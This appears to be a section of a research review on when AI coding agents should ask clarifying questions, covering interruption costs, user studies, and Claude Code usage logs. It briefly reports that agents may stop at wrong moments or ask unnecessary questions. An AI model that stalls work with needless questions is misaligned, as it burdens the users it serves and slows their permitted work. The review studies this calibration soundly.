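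The results also show how much an agent can learn from having a plan rejected. The average losses of GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 on their first plans, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 after up to two revisions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, because it learned from a rejected plan that something had changed.

### What this means for gains measured in simulation

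A cooperative simulated user can distort the measured gain from asking in two ways that partly cancel out. Its full and accurate answers make each question more valuable, so tests such as LHAW, in which the agent gets no second chance, probably overstate the gain. But when the user can correct a wrong result, a simulated user that explains exactly what was wrong also makes guessing more attractive. An agent has more reason to ask first when working with people who say only "that's wrong".

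The one direct comparison in Ask2Decide is too small to settle which effect is larger. On 24 tasks, each run once, replacing the ordinary operator with CalOp raised the number of impossible first plans from 14 to 16, but also the number of perfect final plans from 17 to 20. Under both operators, supplying the facts at the start made far more difference than the choice of operator, so the value of the missing information depends much less on the simulator than an agent's score for obtaining it does.

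The image study with 76 participants showed that a trained model's questions can help real people too, but those participants had no other tasks to do.

### What an interruption takes from the user

Researchers weighed the benefit of an interruption against its burden long before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) illustrated the idea with LookOut, a Microsoft system for scheduling meetings. Mutlu's lecture slides on the paper describe LookOut as an email assistant that decided when to help, and quote Horvitz's principle that a system should balance the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting.

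How much an interruption bothers people depends on when it comes. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), had 16 students edit documents, summarise videos and search the web. Occasionally, a news story filled the screen and the student had to choose a headline for it. Interruptions between two steps, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, caused 56 percent less annoyance than those in the middle of a step and 43 percent less than those at random moments.

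An agent that follows this advice would wait until the user pauses to ask its question. That may be too late for the answer to help much, given the finding that some answers lose most of their value within the first third of a task.

Answering questions may burden people without slowing their other work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager answering emails while a "supervisor" contacted them with questions about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the questions, they finished in 20 to 21 minutes, compared with 23 minutes without interruptions. They made no more errors, though their emails were slightly shorter. But their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. They finished no faster when the questions related to the emails than when the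 questions were about an office party, so an agent can't assume that a relevant question is harmless.

Programmers may need much longer to recover from an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates of 10 to 15 minutes for someone fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for someone working on software architecture or security. These estimates would reverse the earlier conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4.5's six questions per extra task in LHAW take much less time than the hour saved. If each question required 10 minutes of recovery on top of a minute to answer, the six would take 66 minutes, and GPT-5.2's 15 would take almost three hours.

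The true figure must vary widely. A question barely interrupts a user who is watching the agent work, but it may greatly disrupt one who has turned to another project. If the agent puts several questions in one message, the user has to recover from only one interruption.

### Recent studies of the burden

Studies of current AI systems mostly measure things related to the burden of questions, not the burden itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83 percent said coding agents reduced their workload. Yet 63 percent found at least five of ten kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Supervision includes much more than answering questions, so the survey can't show how much of the strain comes from answering them.

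*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested features that deliberately slow people down, such as a timer, and each raised participants' reported workload compared with ordinary ChatGPT. But in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), 30 participants said that an AI assistant's unprompted offers of help had not generally disrupted their work. People evidently don't resent every interruption, but they may welcome an offer of help more than a request for it.

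*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) comes closer to addressing the burden of interruptions by limiting how many times agents can interrupt. However, its annotators judged that burden by reading pairs of simulated conversations, without being interrupted themselves. *CONTRA* leaves the effect of its questions on developers' effort to future work. The penalties per question in the decision-theoretic experiments are therefore still based on little measurement.

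### How often deployed agents ask

Two large sets of records, both mainly from Claude Code, cover agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

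Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13 percent of the stops concerned vague or incomplete requests, which most tests recreate by deleting details from instructions. In the largest group, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches. Such choices often arise only after the agent has looked at the code, and the user may have had no opinion until the agent asked. A test with one correct hidden answer can't represent that kind of question well.

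Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. The sessions average about 13 user messages, so if Claude Code's sessions are typical in length, it asked roughly two questions in every five sessions.

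Baumann and colleagues were surprised that this rate is much lower than Anthropic's. Their users also interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, in 4.5 percent of turns, whereas Anthropic found the reverse. The developers they studied had chosen to install logging software and worked on public code, while Anthropic's records cover its whole user base. The two studies may also differ in how they define a clarification and in their mix of tasks, so neither rate should be taken as typical of agents in general.

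### How users respond

The records contain more information about how users intervene than about how they answer an agent's questions. In Anthropic's data, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action about twice as often as new users. They seem to supervise by watching for trouble instead of checking every step, so they may be looking at something else when the agent asks a question.

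About 32 percent of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases the agent could have asked first, but in others it had made a mistake that no question would have prevented.

In SWE-chat, users also objected to the result after about 46 percent of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues argue that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. The contrast between 3 percent and 46 percent doesn't show how many more questions the agents should have asked. Users may object because the agent misunderstood the request, because it wrote faulty code, or because it did exactly what they asked and they now want something else, and only a misunderstanding calls for a question.

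### What developers say about when to ask

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to train their models to do the same. It considers this a safety property because an agent that stops when it is unsure limits its own autonomy without waiting for a person to step in. It also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

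OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in AM-Bench, has a tool that lets an agent ask the user one to three questions and wait for the answers. Its documentation page, *Ask user*, reserves the tool for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". It rules out using the tool for routine confirmation, or for anything the agent can derive from the request, the code or "a sensible default".

The rule works only if the agent can tell which defaults are sensible. A calendar year is a sensible default for many companies, so the agent with the sales report might have followed the rule and still kept its wrong guess.

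OpenClaw gives the tool for asking the user questions only to the main agent, not to the subagents it delegates work to. This prevents several agents from questioning the user at once. But if a subagent discovers that something is missing, the user will hear about it only if the main agent passes the question on. Such delegation is common in coding, where Claude Code used at least one subagent in 48 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat.

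### Why usage records don't give the value of a question

Neither Anthropic's report nor the main analysis of SWE-chat addresses whether agents succeed more often when they ask. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session, but they use the ratings to study failures, not questions. The nearest figures come from Anthropic's own staff, who saw Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks double between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Those interventions were not clarifying questions, and the model, the product and the staff's experience with it could all have changed over those months.

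SWE-chat is public, but comparing its sessions with and without questions would be misleading, because agents ask more often when the work is hard. Questions can therefore appear to do harm even when they help. Suppose an agent has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 90 percent of the easy tasks whether it asks or not, but asking raises its success on the hard ones from 40 to 60 percent. If it asks about 10 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, it succeeds in 66 percent of the sessions with questions and 70 percent of those without.

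The error can also go the other way, making questions look more useful than they are. A user who is present to answer a question may also catch other mistakes, and the benefit of the user's attention would then be attributed to the question. Sorting sessions by difficulty would help with the first problem, but not with this one.

Records of an agent's success are uncertain because people and benchmarks can disagree. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 71 percent of the conversations tau-bench scored as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. A question that reassured a customer could improve people's ratings without changing the tau-bench score.

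The records don't show how the same tasks would have turned out if the agent had not asked. A developer could find out by randomly choosing some of the questions an agent is about to ask and having it state an assumption and carry on instead. The difference in results between the two groups would be the gain from asking, measured with real users and real work. The experiment would be reasonable only for work that is easy to undo, such as a draft report. It would also have to record how long users took to answer and what they were doing when the question arrived.
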